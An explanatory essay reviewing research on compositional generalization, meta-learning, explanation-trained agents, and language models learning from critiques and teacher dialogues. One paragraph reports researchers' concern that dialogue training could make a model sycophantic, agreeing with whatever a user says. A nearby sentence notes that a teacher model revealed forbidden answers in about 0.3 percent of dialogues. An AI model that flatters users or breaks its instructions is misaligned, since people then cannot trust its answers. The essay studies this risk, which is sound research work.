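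The other two functions go between words. "Blicket" puts the second color between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the learner works out "blicket" first and then swaps the result with blue, which gives blue green red green. A fourth color word appears in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, and the learner has to use it with the functions in the test.

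Twenty-five people took the test online. They studied 14 phrases in four stages, one for each function and one for combinations, and a program corrected their mistakes. They then translated ten new phrases without feedback, with the examples still on the screen. Their answers were exactly right 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. These figures count only answers from stages in which the participant had managed to reproduce the examples within three rounds.

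The mistakes had patterns too. About a quarter of the wrong answers replaced each word with a single circle, as if "fep" were another color. Some wrong answers to "kiki" phrases kept the circles in the order of the words. When Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of phrases without any examples, 17 gave each word its own color and placed the colors from left to right. People seem to bring these habits to the task and sometimes follow them instead of the rule.

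### A hundred thousand small languages

Lake and Baroni trained their network by *meta-learning*, training on many small learning tasks so that the network gets better at learning new ones. They started with a standard transformer of about 1.4 million random weights. A program then generated 100,000 *episodes*. Each episode had a new grammar with four color words and three functions, drawn from the same eight nonsense words and six colors. The program assembled the functions at random, for example "first, second, first, second, second". In each episode, the network received up to 14 study examples and one query, but never the grammar itself. It answered with a row of circles, and training then adjusted its weights to bring its output closer to the target answer.

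The program reassigned the meanings in every episode. "Dax" might mean red in one, green in the next and a function in a third, so a network that stored "dax is red" in its weights would usually be wrong. Working out the meanings from the examples and applying them to the query helps in every episode, so training the weights produces an ability to learn in context. For the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the language they had taught to people. They had kept that language's grammar out of training.

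The best of ten training runs got every query right when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answers, but they report an average of 92.9 percent across runs. When they instead sampled from the best run's range of answers, as one might sample from a group of people, 82.4 percent were right.

The sampled score is close to the human one partly by design. Lake and Baroni wanted a model of human behavior, so for some training queries they replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, about as often as people made it. The network's errors therefore show that one network can learn both the rules and the habits that interfere with them, but not that learning rules produces such habits. One of these habits, giving each word a single circle, accounted for 56 percent of the network's errors, compared with 24 percent of people's.

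For comparison, Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer without the changing episodes, and trained another on episodes in which the query always repeated a study example. Both predicted people's answers poorly, so neither the architecture nor practice at looking things up was enough. A symbolic program that was given the correct grammar and made random errors did better, but not as well as the meta-trained network. When the researchers added the human habits to the program, it predicted people's answers almost exactly as well as the network, although the network had to infer the grammar from examples.

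The network had a clear advantage only on the phrases that people interpreted without examples. It had trained on some participants' guesses, and it predicted the others' guesses much better than the program did.

Meta-learning also solved the "jump" problem. Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of words in the SCAN training material, so that the network had to infer each meaning from its examples. The error rate fell from 99 percent to 0.2 percent. They also tested GPT-4, the strongest language model available to them in 2023, on the invented language. Its accuracy was 58 percent at best, and 14 percent when they shuffled the examples. That is a weak result for a model trained on so much text, though three years later it is little evidence about current models.

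### New items, familiar families

The network's success is open to an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised in 1998, which Russin (2023) recounts in *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks*. Marcus argued that networks generalize only by filling in between their training examples, whereas people can go beyond theirs. A query in the invented language is new relative to the 14 study examples, but the network has already practiced 100,000 other languages from the same family.

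Lake and Baroni accept this limit, writing that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practiced ones, but won't by itself enable a standard network to handle episodes unlike those. In their own tests, the network failed every time on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than it had practiced, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. It also can't process a word outside its eight-word vocabulary, because it has no numbers to represent one.

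The novelty of the test languages is open to dispute. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that 179 used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stood for each function. A network could do well on these by recognizing the combination and working out which word went with which function. This does not apply to the language people learned, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its combination from training, whatever the labels. They also tested 26 single functions that had never occurred in training, and the network applied them correctly more than 99 percent of the time. However, each of these functions arranged eight items, and the network had practiced many other arrangements in that format.

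Woydt and colleagues also found languages on which the network did badly, the worst being one where it answered 41 percent of the queries correctly. One word in that language meant "twice" and another "thrice", and the only study example of "twice" combined both words, turning one circle into six. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could divide six by three to work out "twice". The network regularly treated "twice" as "thrice". Woydt and colleagues appear to have used the version trained to make human mistakes, so they could expect some errors, but fewer than it made.

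Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided that complication by testing the version trained on correct answers. They kept the study examples and the language people had learned, and randomly generated 100 new queries. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment of words to colors, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

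Let "zup" stand for the word that appears only by itself, and let it mean yellow. Lake and Baroni had tested "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network got right. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first word to "dax", the answer should have been yellow yellow yellow red yellow red, but the network got it right in only 46 percent of assignments. The original phrase was an easier test because its answer is six yellow circles even if "blicket" is wrongly applied last, to everything after it. With "dax" in front, the two readings give different answers.

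Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their fixed order was the problem. This raised the score to 64 percent, but success still depended on which color the isolated word stood for. With the examples in fixed order, the network was right 62 percent of the time when the word meant green and 16 percent when it meant yellow. Nothing in the language distinguishes yellow from green, so a rule that applied to any color would work equally well for both.

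Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers. The network could learn functions that repeated a color between two and eight times, the range it had practiced, though less well towards the upper end. It could not learn to repeat a color nine times, or once. The failure at nine might be due to the length of the output rather than the rule, much as some Sudoku networks failed on a grid of a different size. The failure at one is harder to explain this way, because a single circle is no longer than the outputs the network had practiced. When the researchers trained a new network without any functions of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a color four times, despite practicing with three and five. Together with the 26 successful functions, this suggests that the network can fill small gaps among densely practiced cases, but not the gap left by a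 missing whole number.

Nobody has tested people on these harder items. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way. They are very likely right about "four times", but less clearly right about the 100 random phrases, some of which people might also get wrong.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) gives a more general reply. Meta-learning has two loops. The outer loop changes the weights and generalizes only to episodes of a familiar kind. The inner loop works through the examples in context, and training by the outer loop lets it go beyond them. Human compositional ability might also be an inner loop, trained by a lifetime of experience or by evolution. If so, people would have the same kind of limits in less obvious places. This makes the network's failures less damning in principle, but the reply would be more convincing if somebody found those limits in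 people.

### Incentive and practice

Lake and Baroni propose that incentive and practice can sharpen systematic thinking. They point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. They don't claim that children learn language by working through thousands of artificial grammars. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) extend the idea that networks need incentive and practice to other long-standing criticisms of them.

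"Incentive" and "practice" refer to different parts of the training. A network trained on fixed commands has no incentive to learn how to use a new verb, because it can do well by memorizing what each known verb does. Changing the verbs' meanings between episodes creates the incentive, since memorized meanings now lead to errors. The large number of episodes provides the practice. On this view, earlier networks failed at systematic tests because their training rewarded something else, and researchers hoped the skill would appear as a by-product.

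This supports half of McClelland's claim. Training arranged around a skill gave an ordinary transformer an ability it otherwise lacked, without any new component. But a program supplied the goal, the grammars, the examples and the correct answers. The network received no explanations, chose none of its practice and set no subgoals. It also couldn't state a rule, because it could only produce circles. It gained a general implicit skill at using rules, and even that took fifty passes through the 100,000 episodes, while the people spent an average of 23 minutes on the whole experiment.

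The approach is not limited to invented phrases. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends it to abstract spatial reasoning.

### When to group examples and when to mix them

In experiments, people learn two categories somewhat better when they see all the examples of one before the other if a simple rule separates them, but somewhat better from a random mixture if no simple rule does. Psychologists have often explained this by proposing two learning systems, one for finding rules and one for gradually forming habits. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, show that a single network can produce both effects if it learns in context as well as in its weights.

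Their first task used 64 items that varied in two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line. In the rule-like version, one feature decided the category: for example, short lines were A and long ones B. In the "rotated" version, the boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered and the rule was hard to put into words. The network learned from 32 items, either in blocks or mixed.

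A transformer that could learn only through its weights did better with mixed examples in both versions. When the examples came in blocks, the weight changes for category B overwrote what the transformer had learned about category A. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and Abdool and colleagues had to protect their Sudoku network against it.

Russin and colleagues then meta-trained a network on 12,000 other tasks, all rule-like and all presented in blocks. With its weights frozen, the network could now learn a new rule-like task from examples in its context, and it did better when the examples came in blocks. It struggled with the rotated task. The researchers then let the weights change again. When the network inferred the rule from context, it made few errors. Errors drive weight changes, so its weights barely changed and it forgot little. On the rotated task, it made many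 errors, its weights changed a lot, and it learned better from mixed examples.

The second task tested whether the network could combine what it had learned. Five colors and five animals determined positions on a grid. If color sets the column and animal sets the row, a learner who knows the column for blue and the row for alligators can place a blue alligator without having seen one. Learners studied nine of the 25 pairs and had to place the other 16. In an earlier study by other researchers, 47 of 58 people did this after studying in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed study. When the network learned only by changing its weights, it could memorize the nine pairs but failed on the rest. After meta-training, the network placed nearly all of the new pairs correctly when the examples came in blocks.

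The network's preference for blocks comes from its meta-training, which was all in blocks, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that a different training set changes the preference. So the result does not explain why people prefer blocks. The results from two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are more suggestive. Both also placed the new pairs well and did better with blocks, although nobody had trained them for the task. Russin and colleagues speculate that training on ordinary text encourages this, because consecutive sentences tend to be related. Both models are now several generations old, but if ordinary text causes the effect, it should not depend on the particular model.

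The network also retained less of a rule when it learned the rule quickly. When the researchers randomly blocked its attention to some of the examples, it generalized less well and made more mistakes while learning. But the mistakes changed its weights, and it later remembered more when the examples were gone. People show a similar trade-off when a task overloads their working memory. For McClelland's proposal, this means that a well-ordered lesson can let a network apply a rule at once but retain very little of it, so teaching would also have to include practice that stores the rule in the weights.

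### What remains of the case for symbols

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue from results of this kind that networks now combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from little data to a degree comparable with people, when researchers hold both to the same standards. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. These abilities once seemed to require symbols in the mind, but Griffiths and colleagues conclude that they no longer show that human thinking relies on symbols. Two of the five authors, Lake and Pavlick, have taken part in the debate they are judging.

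They still see a role for symbols. Lake and Baroni's episodes came from a grammar, and language models learn from text and computer code written by people. Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem, for people and networks alike, while networks may better describe the procedure, including its lapses. Language models still differ from people. A misspelling or a change of capitals can alter their behavior, and they train on trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

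Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that the point was to explain why no speaker is ever missing a sentence, not to achieve good performance. A mind could use every sentence of a tiny language perfectly by storing them all in a list, much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. But the list would not explain why none is ever missing, since any sentence could be left off it. A system that builds sentences from parts would explain this, because it would need a special restriction to leave one out.

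Their experiment with the missing number gives some support to this argument. Removing one length from the practice material left a gap in what the network could learn, just as deleting an item leaves a gap in a list. Meta-learning seems to make a network as systematic as its practice material, which a symbolic program wrote in these experiments. Griffiths and colleagues could reply that the same may be true of people, whose practice comes from a language and a culture full of symbols. That wouldn't explain why people have so few gaps after so much less practice. Some built-in constraint is a plausible explanation.

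Such a constraint need not be a conventional program inside the network. Paul Smolensky, one of the original connectionists, agreed in the 1980s that symbolic systems are systematic automatically, while making a network systematic takes ingenuity. He proposed networks that represent each part of a sentence by combining a code for the word with a code for its role, so that "Ann" has the same word code whether she introduces someone or is introduced. The Sudoku network with interchangeable digits uses a similar strategy on a small scale, though its built-in structure did not enable it to generalize to larger grids.

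## Agents that learn from being told why

The networks described so far learned from correct answers, or from being told whether their answers were right, but nobody told them why an answer was wrong. At about the time of McClelland's essay, he and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether explanations could help a network learn. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained *agents*, networks that act in a simulated world, to find the odd one out among four objects.

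In each room, one object was unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one. In every other respect, the objects formed two pairs. If an agent had looked at only three objects, more than one feature would therefore seem to have an odd one out, because the agent had not yet seen some objects' partners. In a 2D version of the task, the agent saw the whole room from above, and the objects varied in color, shape, texture and position. In a 3D version, size replaced shape, and the agent saw the room from its own viewpoint and had to remember what it had already passed.

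The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. Choosing the right object earned one point. During training, a program also generated a description of any object the agent stood next to, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. After the agent chose, the program generated a reason, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent had to predict these sentences as an extra task, but they were not given to it as input. They were not used in the tests.

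Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3 percent of the time in the flat rooms and 92.7 percent in the 3D rooms. Agents trained on rewards alone reached 61.9 and 29.5 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. In the flat rooms, the agents without explanations had learned to notice an unusual position and, less reliably, an unusual color, but they hardly learned shape and texture. When the researchers used only position and color, the two groups learned equally fast, so explanations helped with the features that agents otherwise neglected.

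### Which feature counts

Explanations could also determine which feature an agent learned to use when several fit the training equally well. Lampinen and colleagues built training rooms in which one object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any of the three. In the test rooms, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had been using.

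Without explanations, agents chose by color 55 percent of the time, by shape 24 percent and by texture 15 percent. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one of these features chose by that feature 95.5 percent of the time for color, 87.5 percent for shape and 86.2 percent for texture. The rewards were the same in all these conditions, so the explanations caused the difference.

In the hardest experiment, agents had to discover which feature earned rewards. Each episode had four rooms, and the rewarded feature was the same in all of them. In each of the first three rooms, the agent could use a wand once to change an object's color, shape or texture. For example, if a room held two red and two blue objects, the agent could turn one red object blue, then pick up the only remaining red one to find out whether color was the rewarded feature. The fourth room had no wand, contained a different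 odd one out for each feature, and offered ten points instead of one.

Agents trained with explanations succeeded in the fourth room 90.5 percent of the time after paired objects like these, and 96.9 percent of the time when the earlier objects had all matched. Agents trained without explanations succeeded about 24 percent of the time in both cases. Here the explanations named the relevant feature, but the agents did not receive them as input, so they could predict the feature's name only by inferring it from which experiments had earned a point. Predicting the explanations gave them practice at the inference they needed in the fourth room.

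### Why prediction helps, and whether an explanation is just a label

An agent's visual layers and memory produce a list of numbers at each step. Separate output layers turn this list into an action and into a sentence. The agent can't reliably predict "horizontal-striped" unless the list contains information about stripes. Backpropagation therefore adjusts the shared layers until the list contains this information, which the layers that choose actions can then use. A reward is less informative, because it comes only after the choice and doesn't indicate which of many features was responsible. The agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task, which fits this account.

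Giving agents the sentences as input did not help. It interfered with learning when agents also had to predict the sentences, presumably because an agent can copy a sentence it has just received without looking for stripes.

Several control experiments count against the simplest account of why explanations help, which is that a sentence gives the agent more information than a one-point reward. All the agents in the flat rooms also had to reconstruct the image in front of them, which provides far more information than a sentence, but this was not enough for those without explanations. Sentences taken at random from other rooms did not help. Agents given sentences about the right room that ignored what they were doing learned the basic task more slowly and learned nothing in the wand experiment. Lampinen and colleagues also had some agents spend half their training fetching objects by property,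 such as "red". These agents learned the properties but were no better at finding the odd one out.

So the sentences had to be relevant to what the agent had just done. They followed fixed templates with one word for each possible feature, and a row of code numbers could have carried the same content. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions without language would probably work as well if they picked out the same features. The explanations therefore served these agents as relevant, well-timed labels. The agents started with no knowledge of language and learned the words along with the task, through many repetitions, whereas the novices in the Sudoku tutorial could act on an explanation the first time they read it.

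### Critiques for language models

Language models already know the language, but the usual way of training them to reason makes little use of this. The model writes a solution, a verifier marks it right or wrong, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the mark is a single bit of information about a long solution. A model that always fails learns almost nothing from it. A complete worked solution contains much more information but takes more work to produce. A written critique falls in between, since it can locate the mistake or name the condition that the solution broke.

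It is difficult to train a model with critiques so that it still does better when it no longer receives them. Song and colleagues first applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a whole exchange of an attempt, a critique and a revision. The revisions improved, but the first attempts barely did. The model had learned to use critiques, which does little to help users who want a correct answer on the first attempt.

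They then tried *self-distillation*. The model again answers, receives a critique and revises its answer. But training now makes the model more likely to give a good revision as its reply to the original question, without seeing the critique.

This works only if the revisions are scored against a suitable baseline. Reinforcement learning often scores each attempt against the average of its group, so if the whole group succeeds, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing. Suppose a critique is so helpful that each revision succeeds 95 percent of the time. In a group of eight, all the revisions will succeed about two times in three, and the model will then learn nothing from them even if every first attempt failed. Song and colleagues therefore scored revisions against the average score of the first attempts, so that a successful revision counts for more when the model did worse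 without help.

Their second method trained the model to predict the critique, much as the odd-one-out agents predicted explanations. A model trained this way can also critique its own work when nobody else does. Both methods outperformed training on marks alone in logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains a model on its first answers and its critique-guided revisions together, also did better on eight reasoning tasks than methods that used only numerical marks.

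*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback to judge each word of an answer. The model rereads its own attempt with the feedback in its context. Training then raises the probability of words that the feedback made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. The method needed fewer attempts than GRPO, a standard method that compares the scores of several attempts at one problem. Larger models gained more from it, while weaker ones could do worse than with GRPO, probably because a model has to understand a correction before it can use it to teach itself.

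Another weakness is that the method adjusts each word given the text before it, without accounting for how an early word changes what comes later. A solver may choose a first step that looks reasonable but leads to a dead end ten steps later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this kind of training can settle on an inferior strategy even in a two-step problem. This is a serious limitation for goal-directed reasoning, where the value of a subgoal often appears only later.

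*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines outside critiques with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which tend to fail in different ways. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the model directly on written comments, without a numerical score.

### A teacher who has seen the answer

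Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct their answers through conversation with a teacher in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. A student model attempts a problem and a verifier checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model comments and the student tries again. The student earns a reward if it finds the correct answer before the turns run out.

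The teacher can be a copy of the student. Its only advantage is that it can see the reference solution or, for a program, the results of hidden tests. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, and an automatic check of the dialogues found that it did reveal the answer in about 0.3 percent of cases.

Klissarov and colleagues first gave hints to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them further. After several rounds, the models still left many hard problems unsolved. They then trained a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics dialogues. With a teacher's hints, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. The researchers also tested it with a teacher on other subjects, comparing it with the original model and a version trained on single attempts and marks.

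| Percentage solved with a teacher's hints | Original model | Trained on marks | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training on dialogues improved results on all three tests, by an average of seven points, while training on marks made almost no difference outside mathematics. Much of that average gain came from the language puzzles, and the gains on the other two tests were three or four points.

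The trained model also did better than both comparison models on seven of ten tasks with no teacher, including poker and Wordle. Its success rate rose from 75 to 87.5 percent on mazes and from 53 to 72 percent on a puzzle about grouping clues. On most of the other tasks the gains were small, and it got slightly worse at editing code. These results suggest that the model learned something general about using new information, but that it doesn't help on every task.

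In one pair of conversations, the original and trained models both gave a wrong solution to a differential equation because they assumed that the solution tended to zero. The original model repeated its answer twice despite precise hints, the second time without writing any reasoning. The trained model tried a different limit, received another hint, and found the solution. Klissarov and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the change, so it doesn't show how often the original model repeats wrong answers despite hints.

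Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that this training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. The teacher had access to the right answer and spoke only when the student was wrong, so the student never had to defend a correct answer against a bad objection. A good student must also recognize a bad hint, and testing that would require a teacher that is sometimes mistaken.

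In a companion study, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask for feedback as well as use it. Models trained on mathematics got better at using feedback in programming, and vice versa. The models also got better at tasks where important information emerged over several turns, although every training problem was fully specified from the start.

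These dialogues come closer to McClelland's joint activity than the odd-one-out sentences do, because the teacher responds to the student's particular error. They still leave out much of what a human teacher does, such as choosing the problems and making them harder as the student improves.

### What the learner keeps

Training makes the student better at using hints but doesn't store the hints themselves in its weights. If it is given the same differential equation in a new conversation, it may need the same help. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that turning what a model learns in conversation into permanent knowledge remains unsolved.

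Training the model on what it has been told can be a weak remedy. In the tests with invented celebrities, a fine-tuned model could not get from a description back to a name. In the same 2025 study, Lampinen and colleagues used a larger body of invented knowledge to find out where fine-tuning falls short. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A reader told that "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", for example, can infer that gruds are rony. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the articles or put a sample of them in its context.

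The model was better at drawing such two-step conclusions, and at reversing statements, when the articles were in its context than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage was smaller than with the celebrities, and it almost disappeared for categories about which the articles stated only one fact. On some of the tests, a smaller version of the model did worse with context than after fine-tuning, so the advantage depends on how well a model uses context. The study tested only the Gemini family.

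The researchers also tried teaching the model a made-up set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, the model again learned better from context than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when a short remark identifying the types of function involved came before each answer, but not when the remark came after. This suggests that the remark helped mainly as a step towards the answer, whereas in the odd-one-out task a reason given after the choice could still teach the agent something.

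The other 2025 study, on latent learning, gives an especially clear example of a learner that can state something it can't use. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer on the definitions of 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others, and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a coded message. The trained model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the unpracticed symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it almost always failed.

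In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to them when they returned hungry or thirsty. Lampinen and colleagues built a similar test for agents, using mazes that contained 20 objects. In training, the agents were sent to 15 of the objects and only passed the other five. The agents did worse than the rats, and later had much more trouble finding those five objects than the other 15.

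Lampinen and colleagues' remedy is *episodic memory*, a memory for particular events. It draws on a theory of the brain that McClelland helped develop in the 1990s, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex learns general patterns slowly. McClelland and his colleagues originally emphasized that separate storage protects old knowledge from new learning, while the 2025 study focuses on using stored memories flexibly.

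In the tests, the memory returned several past episodes, at least one of them relevant. With this help, the model encoded the unpracticed symbols and also reversed facts it could not reverse before. The maze agents improved too, but still often failed to reach the five objects. Irrelevant episodes did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having more text in context.

The researchers picked the relevant episodes, so the system never had to search for them. Training on inferences that a model wrote out in advance, as with the celebrities, also avoids the search, but someone then has to guess which inferences will matter later.

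The weights may also be less rigid than the codebooks suggest. Lampinen and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiment, in which a model learned from separate texts that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) found that models can learn a function's code in training and later carry out the function without seeing the code. Lampinen and colleagues say that success rates in studies of this kind are usually low, and that simple association may explain the German answers.

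Even when a model had the right episode available, it needed training to use it. The training material for the reversal test normally included some texts that stated a fact and its reverse together, and the codebook material included texts with both a definition and a coded message. When the researchers removed these texts but kept the memory, accuracy on the critical tests was only about 12 percent for reversals and 6 percent for codebooks. In these experiments, the memory, the new component that McClelland suspected might be necessary, worked well only when the model had also trained on such texts.

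## Subgoals and checking in an arithmetic puzzle

In the Sudoku experiments with small transformers, the researchers broke the strategy into smaller questions, and the networks learned to answer them. A solver working alone must also decide which smaller questions to ask. The number game Countdown is a convenient test of this skill. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target.

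Take the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, and suppose the player must use every number exactly once. A solver might write:

| What the solver writes | Habit |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30. | Checking a result |
| I'll drop that and start from the target. | Abandoning a path |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so if the 4 comes last, the other numbers must give 8. | Reasoning backwards |
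| Next, make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Setting a subgoal |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | None (plain calculation) |
| 8 × 4 = 32, and every number appears once. | Checking a result |

The subgoal turns a puzzle with four numbers into one with three, though a subgoal may be impossible to reach. The solver could have looked for 28, planning to add the 4, or for 36, planning to subtract it, but 25, 30 and 3 can't make either.

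The 5 in the fifth line is an intermediate result but not a subgoal, because the solver did not aim for it before calculating it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the same criterion when it uses a language model to classify the steps in a chain of thought. Each step gets exactly one label, so a solver who wrote "I need 8 to reach 32" would get credit for either a subgoal or backward reasoning, but not both. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has its judge count each habit separately. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

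### Two small models learn the game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for these four habits in two language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion weights. They trained both by reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The models made four attempts at each puzzle. They earned one point for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format, but nothing for using the habits.

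Both models began with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent correct. Llama finished at about 30 percent. Gandhi and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count the habits in the answers. Even before training, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama, and its checking and backtracking increased along with its score. Llama showed few of them throughout. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights used the habits less than the small Qwen and rarely backtracked.

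Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions showing chosen habits and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these solutions before the reinforcement learning. They call this *priming*. One set of solutions showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other habit. The primed Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen.

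Llama might have benefited simply from learning to write longer answers, which give a model more room to calculate. To test this, the researchers primed it with solutions that had no reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. It then reached only 30 to 35 percent, about the same as without priming.

The researchers also made a set of solutions that showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama did as well after training on these as after training on correct solutions. A solver can set a sensible subgoal, check it properly and still get the final answer wrong. The examples presumably taught Llama how to search, and the rewards then taught it which searches succeed.

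The evidence is weaker for subgoals than for backtracking. Every priming set that showed any habits included backtracking, so the study didn't test whether subgoal setting helps by itself. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward reasoning. Each of the two reduced habits persisted when the priming had paired it only with backtracking. One likely reason for the decline is that a puzzle with four small numbers has few enough combinations for trial and error to work, so planning saves little effort. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favor other habits.

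### Where the habits come from

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already appears in some successful attempts. If so, a model must get its first subgoals from somewhere else, and the obvious source is text. The researchers searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing and found that checking and backtracking were rare, which is unsurprising, since people usually publish the finished solution without the false starts.

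They then selected documents that showed the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They made a control set of the same format and size, 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), from documents with little sign of the habits. Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown after further training on the first set, but improved little after training on the control set. However, they had told the rewriting model to include the habits, so it may have added some that were not in the original documents.

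*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found that such habits can carry over from puzzles to mathematics. The study fine-tuned a model on a teacher model's solutions to non-mathematical puzzles, then gave it hard olympiad problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's checks per solution rose from 0.1 to 4.0, and it began to try out hypotheses and occasionally backtrack.

A different experiment suggests that rewards can do more than select among existing habits. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The network first practiced only single steps. It then had to reduce long strings to one letter, and its reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Its answers were limited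 to 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step of the harder problems.

Before the reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by shrinking "bae" to "a" without writing "bc" in between, although its earlier training had contained no merged steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplified logical circuits. The model's shortcuts also worked with new variables.

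Whether the new procedures emerged still depended on how the first stage of training had organized the single steps into longer reductions. This qualifies Gandhi and colleagues' argument but does not overturn it, because the network combined steps it already knew.

It also matters whether a model learns from its own attempts or from supplied answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on Countdown in both ways and compared solutions of different shapes. Some build up a single running result, as in the example above, while others need two separate results before the last operation. When the model learned from its own attempts, it mastered the practiced shapes in exactly the opposite order from when it learned from supplied answers.

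On this evidence, language models get the habit of setting subgoals mainly by imitating text, and rewards then strengthen, weaken or recombine what they have imitated. The effect of priming supports McClelland's emphasis on teaching, since a thousand examples of how to work were enough to change what Llama could learn from practice. But Qwen showed such habits before any priming, presumably having acquired them from its original training data, without the joint activity that McClelland thought important.

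### People thinking aloud

Countdown has a fixed target and an answer that anyone can check, but many human goals have neither. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on a wider range of problems.

They drew on cognitive science to list 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

- **Properties of valid reasoning**, such as consistency.
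- **Controls**, which are self-awareness, awareness of context, choice of strategy, goal management and evaluation.
- **Ways of organizing knowledge**, such as by cause or in a hierarchy.
- **Operations**, such as verification, backtracking and backward reasoning.

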